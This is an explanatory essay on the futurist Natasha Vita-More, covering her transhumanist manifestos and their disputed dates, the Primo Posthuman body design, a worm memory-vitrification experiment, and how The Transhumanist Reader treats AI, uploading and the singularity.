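# Natasha Vita-More on transhumanism, the posthuman body and artificial intelligence

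## Who is Natasha Vita-More, and what do her manifestos say?

Natasha Vita-More is an American artist, designer and futurist, and an early public advocate of transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to go beyond present human limits, above all ageing and death. She is best known for Primo Posthuman, her 1990s conceptual design for a whole-body prosthetic, and for leading two of the main transhumanist organisations, the Extropy Institute and Humanity+. She has discussed AI since the 1980s, when she presented a cable television programme on the future. She mostly writes about AI as something that people will add to themselves, but sometimes as a separate kind of being or as a technology that needs ethical limits.

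Natasha Vita-More trained as an artist. Her *CV* (2023) lists a fine-art degree from the University of Memphis (1973), a period at the Accademia di Belle Arti in Ravenna, and a filmmaking residency at the University of Colorado. She earned her degrees in futures much later, with a master's from the University of Houston in 2006 and a doctorate from the University of Plymouth in 2012 for *Life Expansion*, a thesis on the transhuman in art and design. In between, she made performance pieces and videos, at first under the name Nancie Clark, and produced *TransCentury Update*, a cable programme that aired in Los Angeles and Telluride, Colorado, from about 1987 to 1993. (Her own records put the start as early as 1985 and the end as late as 1999.) *Natasha Vita-More*, an artist profile on the digital-art site Rhizome, lists the programme's topics as including life extension, cryonics, space exploration,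 AI, and uploads (minds copied or moved from a brain to a computer).

The philosopher Max More and Tom Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1990 as a non-profit forum on emerging technologies, life extension and the future. Bell had coined the word "extropy" two years earlier. The institute's *Principles of Extropy* defines it as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. The institute published a journal, held five conferences and ran email lists. Outsiders did not always share its view of itself. Jim McClellan's *The Tomorrow People*, a 1995 cover story in the British newspaper *The Observer*, introduced the group as "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

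Vita-More followed More as president of the Extropy Institute, but sources give different dates for her term. Her CV alone gives 2002 to 2005, 2002 to 2006 and 2003 to 2006. The Rhizome profile gives 2000 to 2005, and Humanity+'s *Changes at Humanity Plus and Our Future Path* describes her as president until the institute closed "in 2004". More still signed as president in October 2001, in a message headed *Re: 'exi-liberty' list created*. The institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) quoted Vita-More as president in February 2004, and she signed the letter that closed the institute, *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future* (2006), on 3 May 2006. She therefore probably took over in 2002 or 2003, and the closing date of 2004 is wrong.

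Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, is a non-profit educational organisation that runs summits, workshops and online debates. Vita-More was an honorary vice chair, then chair from 2011 to 2018 and executive director from 2018 until August 2024, when she became President Emeritus. Humanity+ publishes the current version of her manifesto.

### Transhuman, posthuman and cyborg

Vita-More uses "transhuman" to mean a human being who keeps changing through technology. In *The Transhumanist Manifesto* (2020), she describes a "biological-technological organism" that continues to evolve along with its technology. She sees this change as already under way, and her examples include wearable devices, gene therapy, astronauts adapting to life off Earth, and people who use avatars in virtual worlds.

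A posthuman is a possible future being whose capacities go far beyond any present human's, perhaps with no biological body. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the term more precisely in a chapter of More and Vita-More's anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). He counts as posthuman any being with at least one general capacity (in healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion) that greatly exceeds what a current human can reach without new technology. A biological person who stayed healthy for several centuries would qualify. In 2020, Vita-More associated the posthuman more closely with machines, specifically uploads and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The definition affects the place of AI in her thought. AI is closely related to what humans may become if posthumans are essentially minds on computers, but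 it need not be involved under Bostrom's definition.

Vita-More distinguishes the transhuman from the cyborg, a word Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline introduced in 1960 for a human joined to machines for space travel. One section of the 2020 manifesto is headed "I Would Rather be a Transhuman than a Cyborg". Her main reason is that people treat the cyborg as an endpoint, the finished integration of human, machine and computer, whereas the transhuman is a process with no final form. She adds that the best-known writers on cyborgs, among them Donna Haraway, Kevin Warwick and Steve Mann, have not dealt with life extension, which she considers the purpose of the whole enterprise. She also writes that "simply adding gadgetry to our bodies" will not make people "modern or evolved".

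This states her priorities clearly, but it is a weak criticism of cyborg theory. She cites no passage in which any of these writers calls the cyborg an endpoint, and a human with machine parts could still go on changing those parts. Her own chapter in the *Reader* quotes Clynes and Kline's hope that the cyborg may provide "a new and larger dimension for man's spirit", which hardly describes an endpoint. The chapter draws the contrast better. It places the cyborg's value in what it attaches to the body, while the transhuman involves changing the biology itself, extending its lifespan and eventually moving the brain's contents onto other platforms. She also rejects the idea of a mind without a body. She wants a person's identity to continue across several kinds of body, "to enhance rather than to erase".

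Morphological freedom is the right to alter one's own body and the right not to be forced to. Vita-More derives both rights from people's ownership of their bodies.

### The early texts

Vita-More dates the Transhuman Manifesto, also known as the Transhuman Statement, to 1983. It is a short verse followed by a few paragraphs of prose. The verse begins "I am transhuman" and closes with "I become." The prose then makes the central claim, "I am the architect of my existence." On this view, a life should express the vision and values of the person living it, and the limits of body and mind are part of what that person works on. Vita-More names extending life, augmenting intelligence and creativity, and exploring the universe as the most pressing issues.

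Vita-More's claim of self-authorship makes more sense as an aim than as a literal statement, and technology brings that aim nearer by turning fixed traits into choices. The claim is literally false, because nobody designs the body, language or upbringing they start with. She partly concedes this when she describes the self as "autonomous yet connected to culture's continuum". She gives machines the modest role of "automated tools" with which people "author our visions", so any intelligence in the tools serves people's designs.

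Vita-More applied the same outlook to artists in the Transhumanist Arts Statement. In the version she posted in October 1998, in *Re: Defining Transhumanism* (1998), she wrote that transhumanist artists merge their work with science and technology to create stronger sensory experiences, and that they want to "extend life and overcome death". They seek "more critical thinking and less mysticism", but still regard emotion as "integral to sensing and understanding life". She asked artists to be transhuman "not only in our bodies, but also in our values".

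Vita-More defined artists broadly. In *Extropic Art Manifesto of Transhumanist Arts* (1997), a web page she updated in 2003, she counted engineers, mathematicians and athletes as artists if their work served transhumanist ends. Her list of transhumanist artists includes David Bowie and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

The Extropic Art Manifesto is dated 1 January 1997. Vita-More launched it eighteen days later in *ART: Extropic Art Manifesto* (1997), an email she signed as Natasha V. More. The performance artist Stelarc and the scientists Bart Kosko and Roy Walford had already signed it, and in *UPdate: Transhumanist Arts* (2002) she reported about 500 signatories by February 2002. She described extropic art as an outgrowth of transhumanist art with more definite goals, meant to put into effect the culture that transhumanist art represented.

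She makes her fullest argument about art here. She wrote that art is more than an artefact because it influences "how we live and who we are". Technology, she argued, now gives artists new material, including the senses, the mind and the body, and artists who work in that material are therefore "active participants in our own evolution from human to posthuman". The manifesto does not give enough support for this last step. It is hard to deny that art influences culture, but physical changes to human beings would have to come from medicine and engineering, and it is not obvious what artists would contribute.

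Vita-More supplied part of an answer later, in her chapter for the *Reader*. She points out that nobody can yet live as a radical transhuman, so people have to judge such a life without experiencing it. Novels and films try to fill the gap, but she complains that they tend towards depravity or excessive optimism. She suggests that artists and designers could give people something more definite to assess. This is a reasonable case for using art to examine possible futures, but it falls well short of showing that art is a force in evolution.

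Others have read the manifesto mainly as art history. *Feminist art manifestos*, a series on the contemporary-art site e-flux conversations, reprinted it in a later wording than the one she launched. The January 1997 text named "self-ownership and liberty" and "reversing aging" among the vital issues. Both phrases are missing from the copy she posted in 2001, where "rationality" has also become "sensibility". AI appears in neither version, although Vita-More thanked Minsky and Vernor Vinge, the novelist known for the idea of a technological singularity, for their help.

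### What the 2020 version added

In 2020 Vita-More turned a declaration by and for artists into something closer to a political programme, with references. By her numbering, this is the fourth version of the 1983 text, after revisions in 1998 and 2008. The old statement appears at the end, after several pages of new argument about health, law and politics.

The boldest addition is the sentence "Aging is a disease." She argues that medicine has become much better at predicting and treating particular illnesses, but that success against each of them would still leave people with a maximum lifespan. Until nanomedicine or some other advance removes that limit, she says, people who want to survive will have to augment their bodies and brains. One augmentation she has in mind is the metabrain, the AI-based addition to the brain in her Primo Posthuman design. She then moves from life extension to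 "life expansion", her term for living longer and existing in more than one kind of matter or body.

Vita-More does not define disease in a way that would show why ageing, which happens to everyone, should count as one. The label matters in practice because it would make slowing ageing a treatment, and treatment is far less controversial than enhancement. But her argument for augmentation does not depend on the label. It assumes only that ageing kills people, that many of them would rather live, and that curing individual diseases will not be enough. Readers who accept those premises may still doubt that new bodies will arrive sooner than a remedy for ageing, and she offers no evidence that they will.

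The 2020 manifesto goes furthest beyond its predecessors in its section on rights. Vita-More asks for legal ownership of body and mind, the freedom to opt in or out of anti-ageing therapies, and a right to cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. She considers bodily ownership urgent already, because medicine's use of AI raises questions of privacy. She had listed self-ownership in January 1997, but the legal form and the explicit protection against coercion were new. Without that protection, a reader could take enhancement for a duty, since the manifesto also calls it "essential for survival".

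She also writes that "human and non-human rights" must continue to evolve, and expresses confidence in "human and future sapience". The surrounding passage is about tolerance and ecology, and she does not say whether a sapient AI system would have such rights.

Vita-More writes that transhumanism has no single politics and includes people of the left and right, though most transhumanists lean towards a "technoprogressive" position. She endorses the Proactionary Principle, Max More's rule that judgments of new technology should weigh the losses from restricting it as well as the risks of using it. She traces transhumanist politics to her election in Los Angeles County on the Green Party ticket, which she dates to 1992 here and to 1991 in her CV.

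### The problem of dates

The dates of the manifestos are a larger problem than that small discrepancy, because Vita-More's claim to have been among the first modern transhumanists depends partly on them.

She has given at least four dates for the Arts Statement. In *TRANSHUMANIST ART STATEMENT 2.0* (August 1998), she wrote that she had revised it from versions "first written in 1981-82". That October she presented the text as her definition of transhumanism "in 1983". Her 2003 web page gives 1982, as does the Extropy Institute's *TRANSHUMANIST FAQ*. The notes to her chapter in the *Reader* date it to 1992, with a revision in 2002. The 1992 date does not appear to be a misprint for 1982, because the same note places the Transhuman Manifesto of 1983 before the Arts Statement.

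The year 1983 is ambiguous because she has attached it to two texts. One is the Arts Statement that she posted in October 1998. The other is the statement beginning "I am transhuman", which Humanity+ now prints under that year. Most of the prose in the second matches the Extropic Art Manifesto of 1997 almost word for word, with "my art" changed to "my life" and "extropic memes" to "longevity memes". A paragraph about how each person shapes society still ends with "Our criteria for art remain open", which belongs in a manifesto about art. This suggests that the 1997 wording came first and that she later generalised it, which would fit the note "1983 v.1; 1998 v.2" at the foot of the printed text.

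She may still have written something in the early 1980s. In posts from 1998, long before the *Reader* recorded the sequence, she dated the beginnings to 1981 to 1983. But the text people now quote as the 1983 manifesto can be securely dated only to 1997 or later, so it is poor evidence of what she thought in 1983.

### Which text went to Saturn?

The same confusion affects a well-known story that one of Vita-More's texts was aboard Cassini-Huygens, a joint mission of the American, European and Italian space agencies that left for Saturn on 15 October 1997. Humanity+ identifies the text as the Transhuman Manifesto of 1983, but Vita-More's 2003 web page links the flight to the Arts Statement.

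Her statements from closer to the launch suggest that the manifesto sent aboard Cassini was the Extropic Art Manifesto. In September 1997, before the launch, her email signature in *Re: SPACE: Cassini Mission Consequences* announced that manifesto's trip to Saturn. In July 1998, she wrote in *CASSINI UPDATE* (1998) that the words "We are transhumans" and excerpts from the manifesto were on their way. In May 2001, she told the mailing list in *Re: Extropic interplanetary Art* (2001) that a CD in space held the text, and she reproduced the Extropic Art Manifesto below. The phrase "We are transhumans" is also good evidence, because it is the opening line of the Extropic Art Manifesto and does not occur in the Arts Statement that she posted in 1998. The statement of 1983 opens in the singular.

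It is less certain whether any of her text flew. The mission carried two discs. NASA's, on the Cassini orbiter, held 616,400 signatures and could include her name, but not her prose. People could enclose notes, but *Send Your Signature to Saturn Draws Huge Response*, a June 1996 release from JPL, the NASA laboratory in charge, warned that volunteers would scan only the signatures. JPL's *Signatures from Earth Board Spacecraft to Saturn* (1997) confirmed that poems, messages and artwork had arrived and that none of them were on the disc. Collection also ended on 1 January 1997, the date on the manifesto.

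The European Space Agency (ESA) put a separate CD-ROM, which did accept written messages, on Huygens, the probe that Cassini carried to Saturn's moon Titan. ESA's *Cassini/Huygens* (1997) invited Europeans to submit messages through a website until 1 March 1997. Ten days later, ESA's *Cassini-Huygens your messages en route for Titan* (1997) reported contributions from all over the world, so an American could evidently take part. ESA's *Huygens Decent Module and CD ROM* (1998) says the finished disc held more than 100,000 signatures and messages. The timing fits a manifesto launched in January, and the use of a message form would explain why Vita-More referred to excerpts in 1998.

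However, none of these ESA notices mentions her, and the claim that her words were on board rests on her own account, which Humanity+ repeats. If they did fly, they were much more likely to be on the Huygens disc. In that case, her 1998 slogan, "Meme Orbits Saturn in 2004!", was true only until Cassini released the probe towards Titan.

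## How is Primo Posthuman supposed to work, and what does AI do in it?

Primo Posthuman is an annotated drawing of an artificial body, and nobody has built it. In *Life Expansion Media* (2013), her chapter in the *Reader*, Vita-More calls it a "conceptual design" that draws on emerging and speculative technologies. In her 2012 thesis, she wrote that it could either replace a person's first body or serve as a second body alongside it. Only replacement could require someone to leave their brain behind, so it raises much harder questions about survival.

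### The parts of the body

The diagram in *Life Expansion Media* labels the main parts. Vita-More had explained most of them in *Radical body design "Primo Posthuman"* (2002), a longer description on inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's website.

| Part | What it would do | Role she gives AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metabrain | Add memory, thinking power and a link to the internet | Designs the artificial brain tissue |
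| Nanotechnology memory store | Keep memories and replay them | None stated |
| Error-correction device | Correct mistakes in replayed memories | None stated |
| Fibre-optic spine | Carry signals through the body and report on its condition | Guides the system over a network |
| Smart skin | Block sun damage, change colour and texture, display messages | None stated |
| Visual sensors | Lay sonar readings and other data over what the person sees | None stated |
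| Hearing | Cover more frequencies and pick out one voice in a crowd | "Intelligent agents" send and receive audio |
| Replacement organs | Take over from natural ones, as a turbine would from the heart | None stated |
| Upload | Let the person exist on another platform | None stated |

In the 2002 version, AI designs the metabrain's "neo-neocortex", an artificial counterpart to the brain's outer layer with tiny robots woven through it. AI also guides the spine in the finished body. The revised diagram of 2011 labels the whole body a "nano/AGI prosthetic" but does not explain what the AGI would control. This is a serious gap because an AGI could form its own judgments, and Vita-More does not indicate whose judgment would prevail if the AGI and the wearer disagreed.

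The spine has the most detailed specification, though Vita-More gives no method for making anything in it. She proposed 60 billion communication cells, one every tenth of a millimetre, to report on hormone levels, nerve activity and posture. These figures are consistent, since a body of about 60 litres contains 60 billion cubes of that size. An optical cable would carry a billion billion bits per second from head to toe. With extra nerve tissue, the system would hold 100,000 times as many bits as the cable carries in one second, which would take about 28 hours to send.

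The metabrain of 2002 has 100 quadrillion synapses (connections between nerve cells), a thousand times the number Vita-More gives for a human brain, and its artificial neurons work a million times faster than natural ones. It includes "contradiction detectors" and keeps working when its owner is slightly drunk.

In the 2020 manifesto, Vita-More describes the metabrain more soberly as a "tertiary brain", a prosthesis for the cortex and the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and memory. It is meant to help the brain where it is failing, store memory and raise intelligence. These jobs need different amounts of AI. A memory store mainly needs capacity and reliable retrieval. A device that replaces damaged tissue has to reproduce what the tissue did, and one that makes its owner more intelligent may have to do some of the reasoning itself. It becomes harder to call the device merely a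 part of the person as it does more of the reasoning.

### Versions, advisers and critics

Vita-More dates the design to 1997 in her thesis and to 1996 in the 2020 manifesto. The diagram in the *Reader* is dated 1977, which must be a misprint, because she told an audience in 2010 that she had not designed a future body until the 1990s.

The design reached a wider public in 2002 as "Primo 3M+". Kurzweil's *Human Body Version 2.0* (2003) presented it as a pioneering concept for the kind of redesigned body he expected engineers to produce in stages. The 2011 revision added the name "Platform Diverse Body" and changed the emphasis from one superior body to a person who can use several. Vita-More's *Substrate Autonomous, Networked Avatar Bodies by Design* describes bodies that work as "mind-driven avatars" and as a "docking system for uploading".

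Her descriptions have also come to give AI more prominence. *Human Body Prototype*, an undated page on Vita-More's website, describes the 1996 design as an architecture of "AI-AGI-ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The 2002 description mentions AI but not AGI or ASI, so she may be applying later vocabulary to an older idea. *Human 2.0*, a Transhumanist Studies page from her online course, connects the design with her more recent writing on AI, nanorobots and computer simulation, in which she stresses the need to protect autonomy. In a 2023 chapter on the same subject, she wanted the rights of humans, transhumans, posthumans and "other types of sentient beings" to keep pace with technology. This would presumably include sentient AI systems, which goes further than the vague reference to non-human rights in her 2020 manifesto.

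The 2002 description lists twelve people as the "scientific team that designed Primo", including the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy. *Life Expansion Media* lists ten of the twelve as having given "collaborative advice". The second description is safer, because neither text shows who contributed what. The names are good evidence that Vita-More consulted experts, but not that any of them had checked whether the whole body could work.

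The 2002 presentation attracted ridicule. Ryan Griffis's *Do You Have the Human V.2.0 Upgrade?* (2003), published on Rhizome, described the project as a plan for living forever "while looking like super-models", compared its diagrams to car advertisements and warned readers that it was not satire. The resemblance was plainly deliberate. Vita-More promised "better performance, lower price" and a service range that ended at the Asteroid Belt, and she reserved the right to replace an abused body with "a used model".

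The point about super-models is harder to dismiss. Vita-More denies that enhancement is a search for perfection. In a note to *Life Expansion Media*, she writes that transhumanists want "obtainable betterment" and blames the confusion on a modernist idea of the perfect body. She can fairly say that Primo has no final form, since its owner can upgrade it, change its gender and even choose wrinkles "for effect". But youth, beauty and good cheer are still the default, because its standard skin is completely smooth and "turbocharged optimism" replaces irritability, envy and depression.

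### What exists already

In 2008, Vita-More predicted that designs for future bodies would be in high demand around 2025. Most of what she drew is still far off, although limited versions of some of its functions already exist.

In her thesis, Vita-More compares Primo with the Personal Roving Presence device, a robot that John Canny and Eric Paulos built at the University of California, Berkeley, to represent a person at a distance. Its operator controls it through a computer while remaining in their own body. The robot lets a person act in other places but does nothing to keep them alive.

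Brain implants are the existing technology most similar to the metabrain. Kurzweil's 2003 essay described implants that restored some hearing or reversed the worst symptoms of Parkinson's disease. In John Horgan's interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* (2020), the philosopher Susan Schneider gave a more relevant example, an artificial hippocampus from Ted Berger's laboratory meant for people who can no longer form new memories. Such a device would do the metabrain's first job, but only for one function of one brain region, and it would not hold a readable copy of someone's past that another body could use.

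The tiny robots in the metabrain depend on a manufacturing technology that was barely at the experimental stage when Vita-More revised her diagram. Her adviser Freitas, in *Welcome to the Future of Medicine* (2013), hoped that medical nanorobots would arrive "perhaps during the 2020s". His evidence was a 2003 Japanese experiment in which researchers used mechanical force alone to detach and reattach a single silicon atom. Building a working machine atom by atom is a far larger task, and the metabrain would need a great many of these machines to work safely inside living tissue.

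### What has to survive a change of body

Vita-More accepts that life expansion is only worth having if the same person comes through each change. In *Life Expansion Media*, she calls personal continuity the "primary basis" of life expansion and treats the material that supports it as secondary. She follows Max More and the philosopher Derek Parfit in regarding a person as something that continues while changing, much as an adult continues the life of a child. In her thesis, she adds that the self develops over time with its "core intact".

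It is hard to say what belongs to that core. Vita-More considers memory essential but rejects the theory, which she attributes to John Locke, that identity consists of memory alone. She suggests that people who lost all their knowledge of facts and events would still have "mostly survived" if they kept their other psychological qualities. Information from the senses may also matter, and it may not transfer to a machine. She concedes that exactly what a person needs to continue "remains unknown".

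Vita-More is more definite that a person needs a body of some kind. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles criticised Moravec and Minsky for imagining posthumans without bodies. Vita-More replies that Moravec is a roboticist who would give uploaded minds machines to live in, and that if engineers can replace a limb, they might also replace a whole body. This is a good answer to the charge that transhumanists despise the body, but it does not show that a mind shaped by one body would remain the same mind in another.

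A hypothetical woman of 80 whose memory is failing illustrates the difficulty. For ten years, a metabrain records her experiences, while her own brain keeps her older memories, temperament and habits. She then acquires a second body.

If she operates the second body by remote control, she survives, because her brain is still doing the thinking. The metabrain is then something like a diary that she can consult from either body. If her doctors move only the contents of the metabrain, the second body receives ten years of memories but not her childhood or her character, which is too little to make a person by Vita-More's own standard.

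Suppose the doctors also scan her brain and copy everything into the second body, which now remembers her childhood and answers to her name. If the first body is still alive, two women have an equal claim to the same past, and their lives begin to diverge immediately. If the first woman dies the next day, it is hard to say whether she has survived in the second body.

Vita-More's theory allows for a hopeful answer. Her "expanded person" can have additional selves in virtual and artificial systems at the same time, so Vita-More might count both women as parts of one extended life. Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, even when strict identity does not hold. On that view, having a copy may be nearly as good as ordinary survival. The woman in the first body may find little comfort in this, since she won't experience anything that happens to the second.

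Schneider, who takes the pessimistic side, told Horgan that an upload would be at best a "digital doppelganger", and that the original person would die when the scan destroyed the brain. She also objects to gradual replacement. In her example, customers in 2040 can buy a package called Merge, which moves all their mental functions to the cloud over five years. She argues that if the self depends on a working brain, replacing more and more of it with microchips must at some point kill the customer. And if chips cannot support consciousness, the customer's conscious life would fade or end even if the system still behaved intelligently.

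Schneider's objection applies more strongly to some of the metabrain's three jobs than to others. Storing memories beside a healthy brain is the least dangerous, because it replaces nothing. Helping a failing brain is riskier, because the device would take over more as the tissue declined, until little of the original was left. Raising intelligence could also change someone's character too abruptly, so she would prefer slow, biological enhancement.

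Both of Schneider's arguments depend on premises she does not claim to know are true, so neither proves that a metabrain would kill its owner. She calls herself a transhumanist and says she might gamble on brain chips if she had a month to live. But an owner with decades of healthy life ahead would be taking a risk that nobody can yet measure, which is reason enough to refuse the more radical versions.

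Vita-More does not seem to have answered Schneider directly, although she has discussed the underlying problem. Danaylov (2013) lists identity across different substrates, along with backing up the body as well as the mind, among the topics of their interview, *Transhumanist Natasha Vita-More on Whole Body Prosthetic*. Her theory suggests she could reply that people already survive constant change, provided that it leaves their core intact. But Merge is gradual too, so to answer Schneider, she would have to say what the core is and why a machine could carry it. Most recently, Radomski and Vita-More (2026) write in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a paper on preserving pregnant patients at low temperature, that it remains unresolved whether preserving the brain's structure would be enough to preserve identity.

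### The worm experiment

Vita-More has investigated a small part of this problem in the laboratory. She and Daniel Barranco, a specialist in freezing embryos, tested whether an animal could remember something after being frozen and revived. They chose *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, because other researchers had already shown separately that it could learn and that it could survive freezing. The cryonics organisation Alcor, which Max More then led, paid for the work.

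Vita-More and Barranco (2015), in *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, trained newly hatched worms by exposing them to benzaldehyde, a chemical whose smell attracts them, every hour for eight hours while they had food. A day later, they preserved some of the worms in one of two ways. They vitrified one group, using protective chemicals and cooling the worms so fast that the water in their tissue turned to a kind of glass instead of ice, and kept them in liquid nitrogen for 30 minutes. They froze the other group slowly and kept them at −80°C for two weeks. Nearly all the vitrified worms survived, compared with about a fifth of the slowly frozen ones.

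The researchers tested the worms as adults. They released 20 at a time along the middle of a plate marked from −6 to +6, with benzaldehyde at the positive end, and recorded their positions every 15 minutes for an hour. Of the ten groups, each with at least 100 worms, two were both trained and preserved, and the other eight were controls. The lowest average score was 1.34, for untrained worms, and the highest was 4.23, for trained worms; neither group had been vitrified. Trained worms generally scored about twice as high as untrained ones, whether or not they had been preserved.

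This is reasonable evidence that a learned preference can survive vitrification, but it does not show that the memory came through undamaged. The paper reports a difference of 0.72 points between vitrified and unvitrified trained worms. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.305), but that does not rule out a loss, and the difference is about a quarter of the gap between the highest and lowest groups. The evidence is less clear for slow freezing, after which one sentence in the paper reports no difference between trained and untrained worms. That sentence contradicts the paper's conclusion and may be a slip.

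The memory was also very simple. It was a lasting attraction to one smell, which depends on a single pair of neurons, while a person's memories of their life are stored in a brain with roughly 86 billion. More importantly for Primo Posthuman, the revived worms still had their own nervous systems. The experiment tested whether a memory could survive cryopreservation in the same body, and it provides no evidence that a memory could be moved to a different one.

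Others have used such findings to support the narrower claim that long-term memory does not need continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) cites research on *C. elegans* and operations in which the brain's electrical activity temporarily stops. The claim would help cryonics, and reading memories from a preserved brain would depend on it, but uploading would still require someone to read the brain's structure and make it work in another material.

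Vita-More's claims have become more modest. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Simple Animals*, Vita-More (2015) adapted Neil Armstrong's words to call the result a "giant leap" for cryonics, though she admitted that it left the question of personal identity open. In 2026, Radomski and Vita-More noted that nobody had independently replicated the experiment and that it had no direct bearing on mammalian brains. They reported progress elsewhere, including a rat kidney that worked after vitrification, rewarming and transplantation. For whole brains, they cited a preprint that found well-preserved fine structure in vitrified animal and human brains, but also shrinkage and some damage. Researchers have not shown that a whole human being can be revived.

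## What does The Transhumanist Reader say about AI, and what was her part in it?

Vita-More's own designs make AI part of a person's body. *The Transhumanist Reader*, the anthology she edited with Max More, gives more space to AI as a separate being, and some contributors doubt that people could keep up with such AI. The book's 42 chapters, in nine parts, range from philosophy and the enhancement of body and mind to policy and the technological singularity, a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future hard to foresee. The editors combined new essays with older ones, several of them from the Extropy Institute's journal of the early 1990s.

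Vita-More wrote two chapters, "Aesthetics" and "Life Expansion Media", and the second contains the Primo Posthuman diagram. The introductions to the nine parts are unsigned, and the copyright page credits the editorial material to both editors, so nothing in them can be attributed to her alone. Other people wrote all the chapters that discuss AI at length.

Her own work on AI appears once in the editorial pages, where the introduction to Part VIII quotes her 1998 interview with Vernor Vinge for *Extropy Online*. Vinge told her that after computers became smarter than people, "the human race will no longer be at center stage". The opinion is his, but the remark shows that she was asking about AI as a rival to humanity by then.

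### Art and the enhanced body

In "Aesthetics", which first appeared in 2008, Vita-More argues that artists and designers should help work out what enhanced life would be like. She points out that artists have always reinvented the human form, from Greek sculpture to Cubism, and says that technology now lets them work on the body itself. She wants "to enhance rather than to erase", so the new form has to continue someone's existence.

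One of her examples is the Kritios Boy, a Greek statue about 2,480 years old that broke apart over time and had to be put back together. She suggests that people will also need rebuilding as their parts break down. The comparison leaves out the harder problem of keeping someone the same person through the repairs, since a statue only has to look the same afterward.

Her point about perception is stronger. People with altered senses would experience the world, and art, differently. She cites Steve Mann's EyeTap, which replaces the view from one eye with a camera image that a computer can restyle. Designers are well placed to help decide what such a device should show and how it should feel to use. She wants such questions to become a new field of study, much as human–computer interaction did, and says this could "possibly" happen.

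Vita-More says little about AI in the chapter. She mentions it with robotics and virtual reality as a source of new art, and later lists AGI with nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology as "media" for investigating how life might continue. Elsewhere, she lists cognitive science in place of AGI. The difference is important because an AGI, unlike a body of knowledge such as cognitive science, could do the artist's job. She does not discuss what would happen if an AGI had its own ideas.

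The philosopher Andy Clark offers better evidence that a machine can become part of someone. He describes an experiment in which researchers implanted 320 electrodes in a monkey's brain and let it move a cursor by thought. When they routed the monkey's commands through a robot arm, its performance collapsed, then recovered after two days of practice, and the responses of its neurons changed as it learned. Clark concludes that brains can absorb new equipment into their model of the body. This supports the idea of a prosthetic body more than the idea of a metabrain, since an arm does none of its owner's reasoning.

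### Building minds and copying them

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who was then vice chair of Humanity+, makes the book's most enthusiastic case for AI. He quotes at length from an article he wrote for a 2009 World Economic Forum meeting, in which he called creating beneficent, smarter-than-human AI humanity's top priority. He reasoned that such an AI, with "the proper motivational system", would solve any hard problem better than people could, and that it could also design a better AI, which could design a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good had called this process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

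Goertzel believed that researchers already had most of what they needed. They could take a diagram of the mind from cognitive science, find an algorithm for each part and run the whole system on a network of computers, as his OpenCog project was trying to do. To explain why so few people were trying, he cited rough figures from the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss. In 2002, Voss estimated that 80% of AI researchers did not believe in general intelligence, and that 80% of the rest thought it impossible or very distant. Of those who remained, 80% worked on narrower projects, and 80% of the others had the wrong theory, which leaves about one researcher in 625.

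Goertzel also expects people to merge with AGIs, which sounds like Vita-More's metabrain. But he thinks the merger could make the ordinary sense of self, including the feeling of free will, obsolete or unrecognisable. Vita-More wants enhancement to leave a person's core intact, so even a merger that went as Goertzel hopes might not meet her standard.

Randal Koene proposes copying existing minds. He coined the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 for a three-step process: find out how much of a brain's detail matters, build tools to record that detail in one individual, and reproduce it on another machine. He compares this to copying a computer program line by line without fully understanding it. A simulation is like a new program based on the common features of fifty others, and would not reproduce any particular person. Koene describes a project by David Dalrymple to test the approach on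 *C. elegans*, the worm that Vita-More later used in her memory experiment.

The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle estimates how large a computer an upload would need. A record of every atom in the brain would take about 10²⁸ bits, while a record of every neuron and synapse would take about 10¹⁸. A lifetime's memories might need only a little over a billion bits, because Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research found that people retained about two bits per second, whether they were learning words, pictures or music. Merkle settles on 10¹⁸ bits and 10¹⁶ operations per second.

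Merkle argues that if neither the upload nor anyone else can detect a change, there is little reason to doubt that the person has survived. His method would destroy the original brain, but two copies of the same person could both pass that test.

In his chapter, a talk from the mid-1990s about how a machine could understand anything, Marvin Minsky argues that understanding is not a single process. People know a chair by its shape, its feel, its use and its price, and when one way of thinking about it fails, they switch to another. He says AI researchers kept getting stuck because each chose only one way to represent knowledge. He dismissed neural networks as a fad, which was a bad misjudgement, since today's leading AI systems are built on them. His complaint that people cannot easily reason with knowledge stored in a network's numbers has held up better.

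### Moravec's bodiless minds

Vita-More replied to Katherine Hayles that Hans Moravec would give uploaded minds machines to live in. Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace" creates a problem for that reply. He begins with a similar view, arguing that an uploaded person would need at least a simulated body because people deprived of all sensation soon hallucinate.

He then explains why the simulated body might not last. In a world of computers, uploads would have to earn their memory and processing time in competition with AIs that had never had bodies. He compares an uploaded human to a diver in a deep-sea suit among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, uploads would discard their simulated bodies and then buy replacements for their thought processes from the AIs, until the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

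Hayles's charge that Moravec imagined posthumans without bodies is therefore fair, at least for this essay. In the introduction to Part IV, the editors defend him by suggesting that cyberspace would be a new kind of body, but Moravec writes of "disembodied superminds". The editors add that other transhumanists might not share his forecasts. Vita-More has good reason not to, because his uploads eventually erase the human form she wants to enhance.

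### The singularity

The introduction to Part VIII distinguishes three ideas that people call the singularity. Vinge's is a horizon beyond which nobody can predict events. Kurzweil's is accelerating technological change, which he thinks follows curves smooth enough to forecast. The third is Good's intelligence explosion. The editors distinguish transhumanism from all three, since someone can want to overcome human limits without expecting any of them.

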